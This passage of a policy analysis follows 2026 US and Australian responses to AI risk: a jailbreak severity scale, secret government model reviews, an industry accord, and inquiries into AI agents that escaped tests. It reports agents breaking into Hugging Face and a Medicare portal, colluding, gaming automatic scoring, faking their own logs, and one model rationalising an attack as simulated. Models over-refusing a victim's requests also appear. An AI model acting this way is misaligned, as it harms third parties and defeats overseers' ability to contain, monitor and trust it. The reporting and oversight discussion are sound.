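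Anthropic attached no deadlines or penalties to these commitments and didn't say who decides whether a new model advances the frontier enough to qualify. Its promises about how it will respond to jailbreaks are somewhat more concrete. It said it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and that it would begin deploying preliminary measures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the highest severity. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

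### How severe was it?

Anthropic's proposed severity scale is meant to settle such disputes before they reach the White House. It rates jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, explains that assessors add up scores for the four criteria to get an initial rating. For example, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would get CJS-4, while help with an attack that common tutorials already teach would get CJS-0.

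The table applies the four criteria to Amazon's finding. The ratings are illustrative and come from neither Anthropic nor the government. The middle column shows the ratings if Anthropic's comparison is correct, and the last column shows them if the technique also revealed flaws that other models miss.

| Criterion | If other models do equally well | If Fable 5 finds flaws that others miss |
|---|---|---|
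| Capability gain | 0, which ends the scoring | 3 out of 4 |
| Breadth | Would be medium: many flaws, but one type of task | Medium |
| Ease of weaponisation | Would be medium: a simple request, then manual work | Medium |
| Discoverability | Would be high: an ordinary request, public since mid-June | High |
| Initial rating | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0 |

The capability score largely determines how a finding is rated. If the score is zero, the finding is informational, however simple or well known the technique is. This is sensible when the comparison is sound, but whoever chooses the code and the rival models has a lot of power over the result, since even a serious bypass could score zero on easy code.

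Anthropic's rules partly address this problem by treating the calculated rating as a minimum, which assessors may raise if they think it understates the risk. One listed reason for raising it is that no fix is available in the near term. Moussouris believed that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, so her defence of the model could have given officials an argument for a higher rating.

CNAS proposes different criteria: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working through long tasks, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people can reproduce it. CNAS would score a jailbreak even when the answers are already available elsewhere. More importantly, it wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models across the industry. In June, that would have given officials their own version of Anthropic's comparison.

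Resilient Cyber also argues that the companies whose models are being assessed should not own the scale. Its author prefers a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards and is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. He is a founding member of the scoring project, so he isn't neutral, but he has a point, because Anthropic would otherwise help write the rules for deciding whether jailbreaks of its own models matter.

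He also argues that jailbreak scores could mislead in the same way as scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which he says Anthropic modelled its scale. Software companies have used CVSS for nearly two decades to rate flaws from 0 to 10. But the score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or what an affected system controls, and US cyber officials have stopped basing federal repair deadlines on it. Similarly, a jailbreak technique that works on a customer-service chatbot is far more dangerous when it works on an AI agent with access to a company's live systems.

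### What became of the scale

In November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft, but the company had already begun using the scale's terms in its safety claims. In September, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its updated models that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. Critical is the scale's top level, so this statement alone doesn't rule out that someone had found a jailbreak one level lower. The claim also differs from the earlier one that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because a narrow jailbreak that reveals one devastating flaw could also be critical.

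Within weeks of the dispute, Anthropic relaxed the kind of restriction that Amazon's researchers had got around. Claude Opus 5, a public model released in July, has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that users at every access level can ask it to search source code for flaws, the kind of security review that Fable 5 had refused to give Amazon. Opus 5 still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers more often target, and Anthropic says the model is far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it finds.

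## The White House's voluntary review of models before release

On 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed officials to design a way for developers to show the government a model before releasing it to others. Later that month, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, but this commitment applied only to Anthropic.

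The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the voluntary review as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. That slightly overstates the change, because CAISI's parent agency already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But those agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public reporting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

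### What the order asks of developers

The order, printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, applies to "covered frontier models". It doesn't specify which models these are, only that the criterion is hacking ability. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to create a classified benchmark of hacking skills and to decide how well a model must do to count as covered. The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. It is slightly unclear from the wording whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The Commerce Department, which issued the Fable 5 order ten days later, has only a consulting role, and the text never mentions CAISI.

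Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could give officials access for a single afternoon and still say it had taken part. The choice of partners is relevant to the dispute over Mythos because, if Anthropic had used such a process in the spring, officials could have objected to the South Korean telecommunications company before it got access, although Anthropic would not have had to comply.

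The order's section on reviews says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. That clause limits only its own section, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department therefore didn't contradict the order when it used export controls against Anthropic, although a company reading the text on 2 June would have been unlikely to expect this.

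The order also does not mention testing models' safeguards, a gap that matters for the Fable 5 dispute. It calls for measuring what models can do, but a model could go through the full 30 days without anyone trying to jailbreak the version the public will use. The Congressional Research Service lists other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the definition may cover too few models, or the review may be too short to find the risks.

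A separate part of the order deals with the software flaws that such models find. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm what they find and prioritise repairs. According to R&D World (2026), roughly 50 organisations using Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse, and that collecting so much sensitive information in federal systems could attract attackers.

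### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May. He postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The earlier version would have given the government 90 days with a model. Politico called the shorter period in the signed order the industry's "latest victory" (quoted in Semafor, 2026, *Trump signs AI order after delay*).

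The Washington Times (2026) reports that the earlier draft already presented the review as voluntary, although the signed text adds the explicit ban on reading it as a licensing requirement. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR, called the change "a minor win" for the industry. He wrote in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the order otherwise seemed largely the same as the earlier drafts, including parts that companies had complained about.

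Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 makes it easier to fit into a company's schedule. R&D World cites a tracker that puts the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At that pace, a 90-day review would still be going on when the next model was ready. A 30-day review takes up about three-fifths of the gap, which is still a lot to ask of a company that gets nothing definite in return. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google nevertheless called the order an important step, according to Newsday.

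### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody can read

Officials were influencing releases before the framework existed. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, "following discussions with the Administration". The quotation is from a letter by five senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). The letter doesn't identify who proposed the limits or give the officials' reasons. The government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market, so even a polite request would have put considerable pressure on OpenAI.

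The voluntary testing framework was due on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official told Reuters that the administration had finished the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking skills (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The official did not say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House had not released the framework or said when companies would start using it.

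A later Semafor column says the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details. It also cites a Politico report that the tests would cover only the top models from US developers and exempt cheaper ones. If so, the review would not cover a strong Chinese model that anyone can download.

### What the public knows about Astra's review

As far as outsiders can tell, GPT-6 Astra was the first prominent model to go through the finished process. They know about its review because Sam Altman told Axios in early September that OpenAI had submitted the model and that the process had been "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, which relays his remark, explains that neither the government nor a company has to publish a review's results or even say whether one took place.

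The framework was only about a month old when OpenAI began releasing Astra, so there was barely time for a full 30-day review. In his remark, Altman did not say how long officials had the model, whether they tested it with its safeguards on or off, whether OpenAI changed anything as a result, or how Astra scored on the classified benchmark. If a developer skipped the review and said nothing, customers could not tell its model from one that officials had examined for a month.

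UK AISI published its results for the same model that month, so readers could compare them with OpenAI's claims. Outsiders cannot use the American review to check what OpenAI says, though it may have been as thorough or better.

CAISI could have filled part of this gap, but it had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of certain AI systems, and in August Congress began to ask why. The agency has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report in El Comercio, *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. The agency dismissed a new director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement left after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this would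 let the White House alter or suppress unwelcome findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the agency more influence and money.

### Should the review be secret?

Semafor's column makes the best case for secrecy. Early access lets the government learn what new models can do before their release, which could help it attack and defend in cyberspace, and no government would want to publish what it learns. The column also argues that the government has no proper safety standard to hide, because the science is too immature for a test that could certify a model as safe. It compares the present to aviation in the 1920s, before decades of accidents and regulation had made flying safe.

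Secrecy also protects the test. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, or to score just below the threshold and avoid being covered.

These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, and perhaps some of the results, but much weaker reasons to hide whether a company took part, how long officials had its model, or whether they tested its safeguards. None of this would help anyone attack a power station. The immaturity of the science is arguably a reason to publish, because outside experts are most useful when nobody is sure how to do the tests. The Semafor column concedes that people would not accept secret methods for approving medicines or testing cars.

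The government has shown that it can publish the conclusion of a security assessment without revealing dangerous details. On 2 December, three agencies announced that US companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies did not name the affected systems but said they had worked with the companies to assess the problem and found no immediate and widespread threat. Readers can't check this finding, but they know that an assessment took place and what it concluded. A similarly short notice about Astra would have told the public more than the single adjective Altman used.

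The five senators, all Democrats, sent their letter to six senior officials on 3 August, the day the White House said the framework was finished. They accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns about Fable 5, but argued that even a justified intervention does harm if nobody can predict the next one. Developers may delay releases, customers may avoid building American models into important systems, and allies may turn to Chinese models that they can download and keep.

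The senators' evidence for that last danger is thin. They say a Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the Fable 5 order, but they don't name the company or rule out other causes. They also point out that the company that OpenAI's models broke into in July needed a Chinese model to investigate the attack, because American models refused too many of its requests. This is a drawback of strict safeguards, but it supports the senators' complaint about secrecy only if fear of the government made those safeguards stricter.

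The letter's nine questions are stronger than its economic argument. The senators asked which standards and laws the administration would use to restrict a model, whether outside experts could help with the benchmark, and how a company could present technical evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw the company can fix, and an ability too dangerous to release. In June the two sides had no agreed way to make these distinctions. The senators also asked which laws let officials demand changes to a model, including when officials hint at export controls if the company refuses.

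The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and urged the administration to work with Congress on a law. CyberScoop covered the letter in *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*, and none of the offices immediately replied to its request for comment. On 10 September, after the 30 days had passed, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

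By then the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, had also written to the White House asking for its release. Tim Harper, who works on election security there, said that the public "has a right to know what the government's interpretation of the law is". His point is separate from the one about test results, and publishing the legal interpretation would not reveal any test questions. Lawyers had disputed in June whether export law covers the use of a model over the internet at all, and a company can't plan for a power if the government won't explain its limits.

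### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI), which deals with how companies check themselves. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for these layers, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

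| Layer | What each company promises | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and keep them from entering systems they shouldn't | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work, and fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls and monitoring work as intended | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
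| Independent board committee | Receive both sets of reports and make sure that the company acts on them | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer addresses containment, which the Seoul commitments of 2024 had left out. An outside auditor could also check the company's logs and settings. But each company hires its own auditor, with no government appointee. The accord prescribes no testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. Under the December timetable, they are to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts promptly may have few standards to audit against. The auditor then reports to the company's own board committee, so officials may learn nothing new.

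Avani Desai (2026), who runs the security assessment firm Schellman, asked in *Schellman CEO* who would audit the auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer, since her firm sells accredited assessments of this kind, but the question is fair. A weak auditor would let a company claim outside approval without much scrutiny. The December announcement, as Reuters reported it, named no auditors.

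Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that the White House apparently "went in the other direction" after June, from government scrutiny of models towards what Trump called self-policing (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, since the June review was voluntary too. The bigger difference is that the June order lets government experts examine a model themselves, while the accord relies on someone the company pays.

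### Jay Clayton's task force

On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Clayton previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and was the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that he has no background in technology. His experience may suit the accord better than it suits model testing, because the accord uses boards and outside auditors, as financial regulation does. But the SEC can compel companies to answer, and the accord does not give Clayton that power.

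The task force adopted its charter in mid-October and has 120 days to report to Trump. If the period began with its first meeting, the report is due in mid-February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get past safeguards. The task force also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Sacks, whose calls reportedly helped delay the May order, co-chairs the council.

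Clayton's task force took its first "action" before issuing its own report, after a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). It told companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The charter treats a legal duty to report as something still to be studied, although the task force's wording sounds like an order.

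On 16 October, the NSA and two other agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. The agencies advise companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings, to use outside auditors, and to resume work only when leaders are satisfied with the safety measures. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, breaking its operator's limits. This definition fits the summer's break-ins well but would not cover Amazon's finding about Fable 5, in which the model did what its users asked.

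Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force had no lasting strategy or backing from Congress. Since September, the government's measures have consisted of promises, advice and deadlines that the companies agreed to. None of the December milestones Reuters reported involves publishing the June framework.

### What the Fable 5 dispute changed

Trump signed the review policy before Fable 5 came out, so the dispute can't explain it. The dispute doesn't explain the autumn measures very well either, since those mostly address models that break out of tests, and AFP links Washington's growing concern to OpenAI's incidents from July onwards. Officials have published no rule on when the government may pull a model because of a jailbreak, which is the question the dispute raised. They lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept the power to impose them again.

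Companies changed their practices, at least for a while. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Fable 5 order, before the voluntary framework existed, and Anthropic promised officials access to its safeguards as well as its models. Astra is less clear evidence of a change, because OpenAI had worked with government testers for years and had its own reasons to be careful with a model that met its "Critical" threshold. Still, the June order showed every developer that the government offering "voluntary" review can also shut down a product within hours. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the order against Anthropic affects companies' compliance.

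This gives companies a reason to cooperate, but not necessarily to be candid. A developer that finds a bypass after release now has to weigh the benefit of telling officials against the risk that they will overreact, and there is no published standard for judging such flaws. A law requiring companies to report bypasses would remove that choice, but companies would have good reason to describe every jailbreak as minor unless the law also specified what officials may do with a report.

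## Lawmakers' questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their agents

The break-ins that alarmed Washington became public in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had got out of a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, the earliest in April.

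OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that the company says it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol belongs to the generation of models whose release OpenAI had limited in June. According to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), the Anthropic incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model of its own. The Opus line is open to the public, but only vetted users can get Mythos 5. Both companies ran these tests with weaker safeguards than their products have, so the break-ins are mainly evidence of how well the companies contained and supervised their agents.

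### From closed briefings to a Senate investigation

Before the summer, Congress heard from the companies largely in private. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that in April both companies gave classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. A committee aide said the subjects included the newest models, the risk to critical infrastructure and Chinese attempts to copy American models. The aide did not mention containment during tests. The first break-in by an Anthropic agent also happened in April, but the company didn't discover the break-in until July, so it could not have mentioned it at the briefing.

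After OpenAI's disclosure, the leaders of the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, asked for another briefing. Their letter of 31 July, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), sets no deadline and contains no list of questions. They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and stop the agents in real time.

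On 10 August, a group of House Democrats led by Casar and Doris Matsui asked both companies for much more, including publication of the incident logs, and requested replies by 24 August. Rozen (2026), in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, counts 29 signatories on the letter to OpenAI and 22 on the letter to Anthropic. The OpenAI letter, also published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), contains 23 questions, many of them in several parts, and the Anthropic letter contains 17. Anthropic replied on 24 August and OpenAI a week later. Casar called both replies insufficient and set a new deadline of 15 September.

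On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat from Connecticut, sent OpenAI seven questions, including whether it had restricted the outside investigators it invited in. The next day, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, announced an investigation by the Senate subcommittee he chairs, which oversees disaster management. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over documents, including internal communications (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Axios reported that Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew about the agents' behaviour. He also complained that the company had redacted important details from its own report on the incident. OpenAI responded that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties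 question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

Ogles, a Republican, had signed the July request, so the pressure was already bipartisan before Hawley began investigating. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* overlooks this in arguing that the pressure had come from Democrats and state officials until Hawley made it bipartisan. But Hawley was the first Republican to demand documents by a fixed date, and as a subcommittee chair he has powers that Casar lacks.

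### What the questions would verify

The lawmakers mainly asked whether anyone was supervising the agents, how the agents got out, when the companies told other people, and how much freedom the outside investigators had. The table shows how fully the companies had answered in public by early September. It draws mainly on The Next Web's summary of OpenAI's technical report and on two letters from Casar, one to OpenAI and one to Anthropic (Casar, 2026), about what was missing from each company's reply.

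| Subject | Answered in public | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July. Anthropic missed its first break-in for about three months. | Whether OpenAI had disconnected monitoring in earlier tests; whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had seen warning signs |
| Containment | OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on 26 May and gained administrator access on 26 June. A misconfiguration left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet. | How often either company's models had overstepped their limits in the past year |
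| Disclosure | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and said so the next day. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July and disclosed three incidents a week later. | Whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency; what Anthropic's rules for reporting incidents are |
| Independence | The investigators of the OpenAI incident published their terms. Anthropic promised a similar review. | Why OpenAI limited the period they could study; when Anthropic would publish its reviewers' findings in full |

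OpenAI's own account reflects badly on its supervision. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, but did not understand what this meant. Casar adds that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the tests continued both times. The monitoring produced warnings, but people did not act on them adequately. The Next Web suggests that the useful remaining questions are why the tests restarted in July and who authorised it. The answers might be in staff emails but won't be in the agents' logs, so Hawley's request for internal communications is more useful than another demand for a timeline.

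The companies were better at describing known incidents than at counting them. In a footnote to its reply to Casar, OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not say how many there had been. Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs, but Casar could not learn which models and dates they covered or whether the company was now sure there had been only three incidents. A detailed account of one break-in can make a company look open even if the total number of incidents, which is more important, remains unknown. The companies may not have known the total themselves in August, since finding every incident means searching an enormous number of records. OpenAI was still searching in October.

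Blumenthal cited outside researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about this by June and had taken steps to cut off access. According to The Next Web, researchers then said that the agents had used at least ten more sites the company had not disclosed. Blumenthal asked OpenAI for a complete list, which he could check against the sites researchers had already found.

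Anthropic had classified its incidents as operational failures on the grounds that the models believed the internet they had reached was simulated. The lawmakers pointed out that the evidence for this seemed to be the models' written reasoning. Anthropic's own research has found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. The lawmakers asked whether the company had checked in some other way that the models held this belief, for example by examining their internal workings or repeating the runs under changed conditions.

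Anthropic replied that it had run follow-up experiments, but Casar said it gave very little information about the results. It disclosed that Mythos 5 had recognised that one of its planned actions would be an attack if the environment were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". This counts somewhat against treating the episode as a simple mistake about the surroundings, because the model had already considered that the environment might be real. Anthropic also told Casar that the safeguards on its products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar said nobody outside the company could check this without the logs.

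Casar's complaint that he couldn't see the companies' logs is easier to defend than his demand that they publish them. Logs of successful break-ins may contain working attack methods, stolen passwords and details of weaknesses that the victims have not fixed. A committee could instead examine the logs in confidence and publish its conclusions. A letter can't force either company to agree to that, so lawmakers may need to use their formal powers.

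### What Congress can compel

The August letters had no legal force. All the signatories were Democrats, who were the minority party in the House and so could not issue a subpoena on their own. But they can publish their questions and the replies, which puts some pressure on a company that wants to seem open.

Hawley's letter carried more weight because he wrote as a subcommittee chair. Senate rules let committees and subcommittees issue subpoenas, although each committee has its own rules about who must agree. But The Next Web notes that sixteen questions and a deadline "are not a subpoena", and OpenAI could still decide how much to send.

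At a hearing, lawmakers can press a witness who gives a vague answer, and a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. But people can decline an invitation to testify. A year earlier, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had declined Hawley's invitation to testify about the company's chatbots, according to the senator's office in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

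A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify. If the recipient refuses, Congress can hold them in contempt and refer the case to prosecutors, or ask a court to enforce the order. Either route can take months. Congress could have used a subpoena to obtain most of what was missing in September, including the logs, the exact instructions to the agents and any messages about restarting the tests. A subpoena could not have made OpenAI run a new experiment or count incidents it had never looked for.

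On 4 August, before Casar's letter, a group of State attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data, because the company might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. The request was modest, but it made it riskier for OpenAI to discard anything.

At its hearing on 30 September, Hawley's subcommittee heard from Chris Painter, the president of METR, which had sent two researchers to OpenAI that summer (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Painter said that agents now work so fast and produce so much that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on other AI systems to do it. He asked for more public information about what models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. Several senators supported him, but the hearing ended without agreement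 on what to do next.

### Six days inside OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best outside evidence on the Hugging Face break-in. It describes the investigators' six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. OpenAI did not pay METR for the assessment but provided computing credits, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth.

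OpenAI set the main limits on the investigation. It defined the period as 26 June to 13 July, although almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. That period excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and a further compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked to add. The questions covered the models, their instructions, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed.

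Most of the lawmakers' questions were about OpenAI's conduct. The lawmakers wanted to know who had ignored which warning, whether the safeguards had been adequate and whether OpenAI's repairs would work. The investigators had agreed not to address these questions, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Even if their report is entirely accurate, it doesn't show whether OpenAI was negligent.

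Within those limits, they had unusually good access. They read or searched about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, along with 1.2 million entries from the main message board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not question the internal model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

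This was enough to show that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. This corrected the earlier public account, given in Casar's August letter after OpenAI's first disclosures, that the agents were searching for the answers to their test.

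They tested how complete their evidence was by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't show much more than that, because even if they had traced every message, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval would be about 96%.

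The investigators were less sure that the transcripts were accurate. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted them, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. But the agents had researched ways to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands. The fakes they found were small and obvious, but the investigators could not rule out a more ambitious deception that had left no trace. A committee that obtained the same files by subpoena would not be able to rule it out either.

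There were over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much for the three investigators to read. They gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators did not catch them lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

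OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They say the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They were always free to publish the scope and terms of their work, which is how outsiders know about these restrictions.

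METR depends on good relationships with the companies it studies, and the investigators say in a footnote that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone to investigate the next incident. They write that this worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. Investigators who refuse payment are therefore still not fully independent if the company can refuse to invite them back.

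Casar dismissed the exercise as "hand-picked investigators" with "six days of supervised access". Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, objected that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week. Hawley said the investigators could see little of what led to the attack or what came after it. These criticisms are accurate, and the report itself contains most of them. But OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, and twice invited the investigators back with more data after they pointed out gaps. This suggests that OpenAI was not hiding much about the week it let them study, but it isn't evidence about May or late July.

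The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones more deeply, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. Anthropic agreed to a METR review of its own incidents and on 9 September promised "wide-ranging access", according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The same article says that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

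### The Medicare portal

OpenAI faced its most serious consequences from Australia, where it had not been testing anything. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

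OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face incident, and had documented it internally by 12 August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the break-in and four weeks after that internal record. It emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI wrote that the model had read internal program files and settings and created a small test file, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

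Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Its security staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. OpenAI was responsible for the first 12 weeks of delay, and the government was largely responsible for the last nine days.

A cross-party parliamentary committee on AI, created in August, questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the strategy chief who had answered the US senators' letter in 2024. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), Kwon began by apologising and admitted that the company's response "was not good enough".

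Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in on its own, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public, and the company had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this kind. That figure counts organisations notified rather than break-ins, but it indicates the scale better than OpenAI's August reply to Casar did.

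Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training and was checking its records back to November 2025. His one piece of evidence for improvement was that OpenAI had reported a newer incident to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a similar breach of an Australian government site, but the committee had no means of repeating that search.

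Parliament can summon people who are in Australia, but it has little practical power over an executive in San Francisco. OpenAI chose to send a senior witness to the hearing, and had good reason to, because it was trying to win public acceptance for its growing business in Australia and the government was considering new rules. Parliament has a much stronger claim on its own government, so it can sometimes get a company's letters to ministries even when it can't get the company's internal files. The timeline came out because a senator, Fatima Payman, requested the correspondence and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of it on 23 November.

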